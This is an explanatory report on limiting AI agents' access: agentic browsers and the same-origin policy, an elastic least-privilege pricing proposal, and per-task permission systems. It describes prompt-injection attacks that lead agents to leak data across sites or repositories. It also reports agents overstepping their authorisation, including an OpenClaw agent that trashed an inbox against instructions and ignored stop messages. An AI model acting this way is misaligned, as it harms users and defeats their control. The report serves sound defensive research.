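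Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can start with less access. In July, Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that the agent could, with permission, use the accounts a user was signed in to. It can also use a fresh remote browser run by Google. When a website there requires a login, the task stops until the user takes over. A hijacked agent in that browser has far fewer accounts to exploit, but the user has to sign in more often. Google may also move a task there if the user's own device becomes unavailable.

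### How seven products treated the boundary

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how agentic browsers handle the same-origin policy (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built harmless test pages on two domains and manually gave seven products the same kinds of requests. They recorded what each agent read, whether it would act on a page, and whether it carried information between tabs and chats. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode.

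| Product | Read frames from another origin | Read tabs from another origin | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | Asked to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
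| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The agents that could do the most on a page were also the ones that read frames from other origins. The more cautious products didn't read even frames from the page's own origin, which the same-origin policy allows. Firefox had this limit by design, because it sent the model only the main page's text. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could even read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

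The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where instructions on one site led the agent to hand over content from another. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for such an attack but refused the researchers' simple instructions. A more sophisticated injection might succeed. The separation between sites on these products was therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection, which is much weaker protection than a browser normally gives.

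The finding about frames suggests that the hidden-frame part of Google's design wasn't protecting Chrome users at the time. However, the researchers tested this by asking for summaries and answers about a page, and Chrome may apply different limits during an auto browse task. The study also recorded only what agents did, so a refusal could have come from the model's training or a firm limit in the browser. All of these products may have changed since.

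Roesner had earlier helped design the system-drawn permission buttons for desktop programs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend isolating agents by origin, tracking where the agents' information came from and reserving some sensitive actions for real users. In the paper, they advised people to avoid agentic browsers for now. By April, they advised caution instead in their public summary.

### When the gate is wrong

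A relevance gate can admit a harmful site or block one that the task needs. Because it checks relevance and not safety, some harmful sites will pass even when it works as intended. A fraudulent supermarket site is relevant to a grocery order, and so is an honest one with malicious text in its reviews. The gate also has little information about each site. Reading the page might expose fraud, but it would also let an attacker try to influence the gate.

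Wrongly blocking a site usually does less damage than wrongly allowing one. The planner receives the critic's reason for rejecting an action and can try something else, or hand the task back to the user after repeated failures. But shopping sites often spread one purchase over several origins, such as a separate subdomain for checkout, and a gate that stopped the agent at each one would make it useless. Chromium has a setting, off in the published defaults, that checks access by whole site instead of by single origin. Turning it on would let the agent move between all of a shop's subdomains, including any that host strangers' content.

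There is very little public evidence on how often either error happens. Google tests Chrome with automated attacks and measures how many succeed, but Parker reports neither the results nor how many needed sites the gate blocked. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Google determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries, which according to The Hacker News (2025) includes making the agent take rogue actions without confirmation. These rewards may reveal harmful sites that the gate lets through, but they don't encourage anyone to report needed sites that it blocks.

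Chromium's code includes a "dark launch" mode in which Chrome checks with the server whether a new origin is acceptable and logs the answer without acting on it. Google could use these logs to count how many ordinary visits the gate would have wrongly blocked.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which a check based on the user's task rejected all 70 unauthorised requests for account access and let all 73 authorised runs finish. Those tasks named exactly what the agent could approve, but "order the ingredients" doesn't name a website, so it is harder for Chrome's gate to determine which sites the task needs.

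Wang and colleagues control the data instead of the list of sites. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes. Before the agent enters data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. It would catch the pasted email that Chrome's gate would miss. In tests, it reduced violations to zero, added 2% to 6% to running time, and had no statistically significant effect on how well the agent did its tasks.

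The zero result depends on the user refusing the transfers that shouldn't happen. SOPGuard would also interrupt the recipe task, because the ingredients come from one origin and the supermarket's search box belongs to another. Asking only about data from pages where the user is signed in might avoid most of those prompts, but it would miss private information on pages that don't require a login.

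## Elastic least privilege: giving access a price and a time limit

In Google's published design for Chrome, a browsing agent keeps access to each site it gains until the session ends, and the list of allowed sites doesn't stop it from carrying data between them. Parkinson and colleagues address both problems in an October 2026 proposal called elastic least privilege. An agent pays for extra access by the minute, every grant expires, and some combinations of access are forbidden no matter how much the agent can pay. Nobody has tested the full design, and the evidence comes from a short simulation and experiments on related ideas.

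### Five limits on one agent

Suppose a coding agent works on GitHub for someone who owns a public project, contributes to another public project and has 48 private repositories. The proposal limits the agent in five ways:

- **Baseline:** The agent can always read the issues on the two public projects, at no cost.
- **Envelope:** This is the most the owner lets the agent obtain without a change of policy. Here it covers reading and changing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests, which propose code changes.
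- **Ceiling:** The organisation's security staff list what the agent may never do, such as deleting a repository, and what it may never combine.
- **Leases:** Each grant beyond the baseline expires, and more powerful access expires sooner.
- **Budget:** The agent spends units for every minute it holds extra access. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, all the extra access ends.

A component outside the model, called the issuer, hands out credentials and enforces the limits on them, so those limits still apply if someone hijacks the agent. The agent sees the price of each option and the running cost of access it isn't using, and it can return access early. If a request is inside the envelope but too expensive, the issuer asks the owner.

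The baseline can also change over time. The system suggests that the owner make a grant permanent if the agent keeps needing it, and remove baseline access that goes unused. Unlike Android's reset, this check applies to each permission separately.

### The rule of two

The main forbidden combination comes from the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025. It concerns three properties of a session:

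- **U:** The agent reads untrusted input, such as issues that anyone can write.
- **S:** The agent can access sensitive data.
- **X:** The agent can send data out or change things.

An agent may have any two of these in one session, but not all three. The rule is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta", except that X also covers changes that send no data out.

Checking only an agent's current access would miss one that read a private repository, gave up that access and then opened a public pull request containing what it had read. The agent would never hold both kinds of access at once, but the private code would still be in its working memory. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky", so a session that has touched sensitive data keeps S until somebody discards the agent's memory. The agent can't clear its record by asking for a new session, because only a new task from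 the owner starts one.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to end a session completely. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a temporary agent does each task with only the data it needs and is then deleted.

An agent could also use helper agents to get around the rule, so helpers inherit the session's properties and share its budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has a similar rule for delegation, in which the second agent gets only the permissions that both sets of limits allow and must obey the forbidden combinations from both. Limits on accumulated access are still rare, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, lists them as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

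### How the issuer calculates the price

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| w | Power of one grant | 1 to read, 3 to write |
| e | Total power held beyond the baseline, the sum of every w | Varies |
| φ | Share of the nearest forbidden combination that the session already has | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| s | Multiplier for closeness to that combination | 1.5 or 3 |
| h | Surcharge on a grant for earlier requests | 1 or more |
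| λ, T | Size of the surcharge and the time it takes to halve | 0.25, 30 minutes |
| ρ | Cost rate, in units per minute | Varies |
| b, β | Current budget and its maximum | β = 600 units |
| r | Refill rate | 5 units per minute |
| δ | How long the budget must be able to cover a new cost rate | 10 minutes |
| L | Constant that sets the longest lease, L/w | 60 minutes |

The cost rate is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

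where Σ means adding up h × w for every extra grant the agent holds. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three rule-of-two properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, s is 3. With all three, the price would be infinite, but the issuer checks for forbidden combinations before calculating a price and refuses the request. Because s applies to everything the agent holds, a grant that brings the session closer to a forbidden combination also raises the price of earlier grants.

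The surcharge is

h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−a/T)

where a is the number of minutes since each earlier request, including refused ones. A request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to h, and one made half an hour ago adds 0.125. The issuer fixes h when it makes the grant.

The budget changes by r − ρ units per minute and stays between zero and β. The issuer accepts a request only if b is at least δ × ρ, with ρ calculated as if the request had been granted. Read leases can last up to 60 minutes, and write leases up to 20.

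These rules limit the agent's total exposure, meaning the power it holds multiplied by the time it holds it. Over t minutes,

∫ e dt ≤ b₀ + r × t + Δ

where b₀ is the budget at the start and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. The agent can spend only what it started with, what the refill adds and what the owner adds. Since s and h are never below 1, each unit of power costs at least one budget unit per minute. With a full budget and no extra credit, the limit for the first hour is 600 + 300 = 900, equivalent to reading 15 repositories for the whole hour. In practice the agent on GitHub could hold less, because its baseline already includes untrusted issues and s therefore starts at 1.5.

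Any budget that charges for access by the minute would give a limit like this. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier, the surcharge and the visible prices add no guarantee. They only influence how the agent spends its budget.

### Repairing a build

In the paper's first example, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in the public project. The agent first requests read access to the code, which costs 1.5 units per minute. Six minutes later, it has found the problem and requests write access. Writing to a public repository adds X, so s rises to 3, and the earlier request puts a surcharge of about 1.22 on the new grant. The cost rate is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units per minute. After another six minutes, the agent finishes and returns both grants. The total cost is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

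Requesting both grants at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, or 240 in total. Returning both after 12 minutes would reduce the cost to 144, saving 96. Requesting them in stages would save another 51, so most of the difference comes from returning access early.

The surcharge can even make asking in stages more expensive than requesting everything at the start. By the same formulas, this happens when an agent reads for one minute and then needs write access for more than about five minutes. Exempting the first few requests from the surcharge would avoid this.

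### An injected request for private repositories

In the second example, the user asks for a summary of the issues on the other public project. One issue contains an injected instruction to collect and publish the user's private code, as in the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 | The agent starts requesting read access to one private repository per minute. The session now has U and S, so s is 3 |
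| 96 | It tries to open a public pull request. That would add X, so the issuer refuses |
| 99 | It holds eight private repositories. The surcharge on the newest is 2.97, and the total cost rate has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute |
| 100 | The budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer asks the owner and adds the next 21 requests to the same question |
| 110 | The budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight |
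| 125 | It tries another public pull request. The issuer refuses because the session still has S |

The rule forbidding the combination stopped the leak both times. By minute 125 the agent no longer had access to any private repository, so a check of its current access would have found nothing wrong. The budget limited the agent to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and the owner received one suspicious request for 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate requests.

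The researchers chose the parameters to show how the model behaves, and they say the simulation isn't an empirical result. A more careful attacker would do better against the same budget. Suppose the hijacked agent still requested one repository per minute but returned each after ten seconds, after copying the data it needed. By the 48th request the surcharge would be about 8, so ten seconds of access would use about 4 units. The budget refills by 5 units per minute, so the agent could read all 48 private repositories without exhausting it, though it still couldn't publish them through a pull request. Because the budget measures how long the agent holds access, it doesn't capture the harm, which depends on how much the agent reads. Parkinson and colleagues partly recognise this. They note that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend that access whose misuse can't be undone should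 be forbidden or need approval for each use.

### Earlier attempts to put a price on access

The idea began as a way to manage people's access to information. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to documents, with riskier access costing more. Researchers later suggested letting employees trade the tokens, or charging them only for exceptional access.

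The closest predecessor is budget-aware role-based access control, developed in 2012 and 2013. Users paid for permissions from a budget that expired at the end of each round, and more powerful roles cost more. Its designers worried that users would find the spending decisions a burden and might spend whatever they had left before a round ended. They also found it hard to set a price for every task.

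An agent can compare prices before every action without fatigue. But the earlier designs relied partly on users wanting to avoid an audit, which came sooner if they spent their budget quickly. The prospect of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the issuer has to enforce the budget. Whether prices also improve an agent's choices is a separate question.

### Do agents respond to prices?

The main evidence that agents need some encouragement to choose narrower tools is ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Yang and colleagues found that many models used a powerful tool in these scenarios when a narrower one would have worked. How often this happened depended on the type of excess access. Qwen3.5-397B chose a tool that bypassed a safety check in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered one, but it chose a tool that affected more people or resources than necessary in only 13.1% of the scenarios that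 offered one of those.

General safety training did little to curb unnecessary use of powerful tools. It cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach a model to do permitted work with less access. Training aimed at this problem reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use from about 65% to 27%.

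*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* gave tools prices from 1 to 10, which mostly just delayed the use of powerful tools. The paper also tested labels that gave each tool's response time. These didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any model, so the effect came from the prices and not from the extra text.

An instruction to use the least privilege necessary did more. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B finished a task without using any powerful tool.

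| What the model received | Tasks finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|
| Neither prices nor the instruction | 18.8% |
| Prices | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 39.5% |
| Both | 51.1% |

Unlike the prices, the instruction told the model to retry at the same privilege level after a failure. Prices can also keep models from finishing tasks. With prices shown, Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2% of tasks instead of 82%, often because it called tools that didn't exist.

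The models in this experiment had no budget and no access to return, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would give access back early. Returning access early produced most of the saving in the build repair.

### Two systems that write permissions for each task

Other systems limit an agent's access without using prices. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in. A logic solver then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. If they would, somebody has to approve them. If they only remove access, Progent applies them automatically.

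For example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first the agent can only search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so Progent asks for approval to add tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that account. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need approval for an email-sending tool to follow it.

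Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model writing the rules was rarely fooled, but they provide little evidence about the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which should reduce approval fatigue.

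A low attack rate doesn't show how much unnecessary access a system leaves open, because the agent may never try to use it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this access by presenting several systems with tool calls that AgentDojo's tasks needed and calls they didn't. One of the systems was AC4A, in which a model writes the permissions once, before the task starts. The table gives the results when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the rules for both systems. The second column gives more weight to calls that could do more harm.

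| System | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without the system | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |

The two left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, but AC4A stopped the agent from finishing about a third of the tasks. When Sharma and colleagues turned off Progent's rule changes, it allowed over 50% more unnecessary access, while the share of needed calls it allowed hardly changed. So in this test, changing permissions during a task helped mainly by removing access.

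Both systems would have let the agent set a rent payment to zero when its task was to raise the payment to 1,200. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 30.1% of the unneeded calls and lowered task completion by 3.4 percentage points, although it faced a smaller set of calls.

### Can one number measure access?

Parkinson and colleagues concede that their prices are arbitrary, but argue that the order of the prices need not be, since writing is more powerful than reading. Changing the prices changes how much access the budget allows, but doesn't affect the ceiling.

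Grants also can't always be ranked from smallest to largest. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to look for the smallest grant that would allow each of several thousand tasks. About 30% of Microsoft tasks and 3% of Google tasks had no single smallest grant. For example, an agent reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, could use either a permission that covers 286 operations in 10 services and allows changes, or a read-only one that covers 565 operations in 27 services. The proposal's weights would favour the read-only permission. That makes sense if the main worry is damage, but if the worry is a leak, the other permission has the advantage of exposing fewer services.

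Microsoft gives its permissions official privilege levels, but these often don't help in choosing between them. For example, two permissions that each let an agent list and create certain access grants have the same level, although one reaches 355 parts of the service and the other 11. Xu generated the tasks from the permission tables, so such cases may be more or less common in real work. When neither option is clearly smaller, a system could show the owner both, but this would bring back some of the prompts that pricing is meant to avoid.

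This also affects systems that calculate the smallest grant directly. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out the narrowest set of OAuth scopes for an agent's plan and asks the user to approve it. It added only 1% to 6% to running time. When two sets are equally defensible, the result depends on how the designers chose to measure size.

### Blocked work and drained budgets

The rule of two forbids some ordinary tasks. An agent that has read public issues can't move code from a private repository to a public one, even if the user asks it to. Starting a new session doesn't help if that session needs the same three properties. The owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted tool would have to clean the data and pass it to a separate session.

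How much work the rule blocks depends on the labels. In the GitHub examples, only writing to public repositories counts as X, but the rule's full wording includes changing things, so editing a private repository would count too. Because the agent always starts with U, it could then never edit the user's private code without an exception. A label that is too generous would let through a tool that can secretly send data out, if somebody had marked that tool as harmless.

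An attacker can also use the budget to block work. In the second example, the hijacked agent emptied it in under 20 minutes, and refilling it would take two hours. The surcharge carries over to the user's next task. Legitimate requests would go to the owner instead of failing, but many such requests could cause approval fatigue.

Visible prices could also help an attacker. If reading one repository has a higher price than reading another, a hijacked agent can tell which one contains sensitive data. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing only broad price bands. In a small test on two Qwen models, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* found that low, medium and high labels worked about as well as exact prices, so hiding the exact prices may do little harm.

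### Access the issuer can't see

All the guarantees assume that the agent can act only through credentials from the issuer. A coding agent that finds a GitHub token in a settings file can use it without paying anything, and the session's record won't show what it read. The same is true of a tool server that keeps its own broad credentials. An organisation would have to find and remove this ambient authority before the prices had much effect. A sandbox that prevents the agent from reading stored credentials would partly help.

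The issuer also has to be able to end access on time. A GitHub App's tokens last an hour, but the proposal limits write access to 20 minutes, so the issuer would have to cancel tokens early or send every request through a proxy. A cancellation takes time to reach every service, and requests already under way may still finish, so an agent could exceed the exposure limit by whatever it does in the meantime.

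## An email agent that deleted messages, and a design that would limit the damage

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started clearing out her inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Elastic least privilege is still untested, but a much simpler design could have prevented this widely reported accident.

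### What happened to the inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. The agent searched the inbox and then set out to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent it four messages, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

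Yue could probably recover most of the messages, although headlines said the agent had deleted them. *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, by Landymore, quotes the agent's later account that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". An agent's description of its own actions is weak evidence, but the commands in the screenshots also refer to the trash.

### The suspected cause

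Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older parts of a session with a summary when the session grows too long for the model to take in at once. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She called relying on that test a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

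The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require checking whether the summary omitted the instruction. Someone also suggested that the text files where OpenClaw keeps standing instructions had told Yue's agent to be proactive. She replied that she had already deleted every such line she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but this is inconclusive because her question had just reminded it.

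Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after four new messages. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw had a stop command, which worked if the user sent only "stop". Days later, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. The release notes don't mention her. The whole message still has to match a listed phrase, and her "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples in the notes.

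People in a hurry shouldn't have to remember the right phrase to stop an agent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents and lists Yue as a contributor.

### Limits in words and limits in the tool

Yue's instruction could work only if it stayed in the text the model was reading and the model followed it. After the accident, the agent saved a rule in its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. Rules in that file survive compaction, but the model still has to follow them. If the agent had been unable to trash messages, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

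Google's mail server for agents comes close to this. *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists tools for searching, reading, drafting and labelling, but none for sending or trashing. However, developers following the guide request an OAuth scope that covers sending. As with GitHub's read-only mode, the server limits the agent's tools but not what its token permits. Yue's agent ran commands in a terminal, so giving it a safer mail tool would have achieved little unless she had also removed its access to the old one.

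An agent might also be able to move messages to the trash by labelling them, because Gmail treats its trash as a label. Google's guide doesn't specify whether the labelling tools can apply that label, so a safe tool has to check which labels the agent uses.

Gmail's scopes alone can't separate these actions. According to Google, the `gmail.modify` scope allows reading, composing and sending, and prevents only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. A narrower tool therefore has to sit between the agent and the account. Veryfront's Gmail connector takes this approach. It requests `gmail.modify` but offers no permanent deletion, and it requires write authority for tools that send, label, archive or trash email.

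### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do things their users haven't authorised when nothing prevents them. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, started with 44 documented cases and created variations to make 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and healthcare.

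Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of unauthorised actions. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting a reply from the user's account is on the list. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes at least one listed action, even if no harm follows:

violation rate = runs with at least one listed action / all runs

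The team tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. Of the 6,864 runs, 1,315 (19.2%) contained a violation. Agents could always complete the task without a violation. An AI judge assessed the runs and agreed with a human checker on 97 of 100.

| Comparison | Violation rates |
|---|---|
| Best and worst combinations of model, effort and framework | 10.5% and 26.6% |
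| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Malicious injections and ordinary pressures, in matched tasks | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Actions with and without direct harm, in matched tasks | 17.9% and 20.8% (could be chance) |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

More reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%, a difference that the average for reasoning effort doesn't show. Even among runs that completed the task, 19.1% contained a violation.

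The ordinary pressures included vague requests, tempting shortcuts, and so much material that the agent lost track of an early detail, which resembles Yue's explanation. These pressures caused more violations than attacks did, so defences against prompt injection wouldn't be enough.

Agents that consulted the user had fewer violations, but the study doesn't show that asking was the reason. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, which real people don't do. Agents often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs with violations where the agent contacted the user, it did so only after its first violation. This is a good reason not to let the agent decide when it needs approval.

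The paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is too strong, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped. The rate could also miss some unauthorised actions, since it counts only the listed ones. The study didn't test OpenClaw, and its five-minute runs left little time for the kind of long session in which Yue's agent failed.

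### A design for sorting 200 messages

Suppose a user selects 200 old messages and asks an agent to sort them. The agent decides to label all 200, archive 120, delete 50 and leave 30 in the inbox. It also drafts three replies.

The agent runs in a sandbox with no stored passwords. It can connect only to its AI model and to a gateway, a small program outside the sandbox that holds the Gmail token. The gateway offers a few functions and checks every call.

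| Question | Answer in this design |
|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | The agent can read the 200 selected messages, see the list of labels and save draft replies. It can't change, delete or send any email |
| What triggers an access request? | The agent submits a plan with the changes it wants to make to each message |
| Who reviews it, and on what information? | The gateway rejects anything outside the 200 messages, and the user reviews the rest. The gateway takes the senders, dates and subjects from the mailbox, not from the agent |
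| What is the scope? | Only the approved changes to the approved messages |
| What is the lifetime? | The agent can make each change once. The grant ends when the plan is complete, or after 30 minutes |
| What happens after a refusal? | The refused messages stay as they are, and the agent continues with the others |

The grant should list individual messages because a conversation can gain a new message after the user approves the plan. Google's server has one tool for labelling messages and another for labelling whole conversations, and the gateway would offer only the message tool. It also wouldn't let the agent create mail filters, since a filter would keep acting on new email after the grant ends.

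**Deletion.** The gateway has no delete function. It moves the 50 messages to a "To delete" folder, which only the user can empty. Gmail's trash is less suitable because it permanently deletes messages after 30 days. The gateway also records each message's original labels so that the user can undo the whole batch. Undoing a batch also helps with archiving, because finding 120 wrongly archived messages among thousands could take hours. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to see what an agent did with their authority, intervene while it works and contest the result.

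**Sending.** An inbox holds private information and text from strangers. If the agent could also send email, it would have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, which Krebs on Security (2026) discusses alongside Yue's accident. In this design, the agent only saves plain-text drafts, and the user reads each one and presses Send in Gmail. Pressing Send approves one message to the recipients shown, much as choosing a file grants access to that file. The rule of two would also count archiving as a change, so the user's approval of the plan serves as the exception the rule requires.

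The user can pause the gateway from a phone, using a button outside the conversation with the agent. The gateway then blocks every call, whatever the agent is doing.

**Continuing after a refusal.** Suppose the user approves the plan except for 12 deletions. The gateway reports the refused deletions to the agent, and the agent completes the other changes. It may suggest archiving those 12 messages instead, but it can't ask to delete them again unless the user brings it up. If the user refuses the whole plan, the agent can still provide its list of suggestions, which is all Yue had asked for.

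If this agent lost its instruction to wait, it might try to trash the entire inbox. The gateway would block the attempt because it has no approved plan and no function for trashing messages. But the design can't ensure that the plan is sensible, and a hijacked agent could still put misleading text in a draft that the user might send.

### Three ways to approve the same work

The number of prompts depends on what each approval covers. The table counts pressing Send as a prompt and requires it for every reply.

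| Method | Prompts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 200 labels + 120 archives + 50 deletions + 3 replies = 373 | The user stops reading the prompts or turns them off |
| Approve one reviewed batch | 1 plan + 3 replies = 4 | The user skims the plan and misses a bad change |
| Standing grant for sorting | 3 replies, plus 1 prompt when the user sets it up | The agent hides or misfiles new messages, and nobody checks |

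At five seconds per prompt, approving each action would take about half an hour, and the user might sort the messages faster by hand. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers also found that people miss more as prompts accumulate.

A batch needs only four prompts, but one of them covers 370 changes. The gateway can make that prompt easier to review by grouping newsletters by sender and listing the 50 deletions separately at the top. It should also highlight messages from people the user has replied to. Subject lines are still a weak point because strangers write them, and an important message may have a dull one.

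The standing grant saves only one prompt per task compared with the batch and is much riskier. Suppose an attacker trying to break into the user's bank account sends the user an email with hidden instructions to archive anything from the bank. The agent could then hide the bank's fraud warnings without sending or deleting anything. With a batch, the user might notice the bank's name in the plan.

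The batch is therefore the best default. A standing grant could make sense for a narrow job, such as archiving newsletters from ten named senders, if it expires after a month and the user receives a weekly list of what the agent moved.

### Measures for judging the design

Five measures would show whether the design works, but each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
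|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | Prompts the user sees, plus the time spent answering them | One prompt can hide hundreds of changes |
| Refusals of legitimate work | Share of necessary changes that the gateway or user blocks | Approving everything gives a perfect score |
| Unused grants | Share of approved changes that the agent never makes | An agent can use all of its access badly |
| Time access is held | Minutes from each grant until it ends, compared with minutes in use | A few seconds can be enough to do damage |
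| Harmful requests approved | Share of planted harmful changes that get through | Refusing everything gives a perfect score |

A batch grant and a standing grant differ most clearly in how long they stay open. If the agent needs four minutes to carry out the approved plan, the batch grant lasts four minutes. A 30-day standing grant lasts 43,200 minutes. An agent that sorts email for four minutes every day uses it for only 120 of those minutes, or 0.3% of the time.

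To measure how often users approve harmful actions, testers could plant changes such as "archive the bank's fraud warning" in otherwise sensible plans and see whether users catch them. If users approve none of 20 planted changes, the true approval rate could still be as high as about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 planted changes with no approvals.

Testers should also count the unauthorised actions an agent attempts separately from those it completes. The gateway might protect the mailbox by blocking every attempt, but testers who counted only completed actions would then miss a serious problem with the agent.

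The tests should use a copy of a large, real mailbox, because the problem never appeared in Yue's small test inbox. Testers could also delete the instruction to wait from the agent's history halfway through the task. If the agent then moves any message without an approved plan, the design still depends on the agent remembering that instruction.
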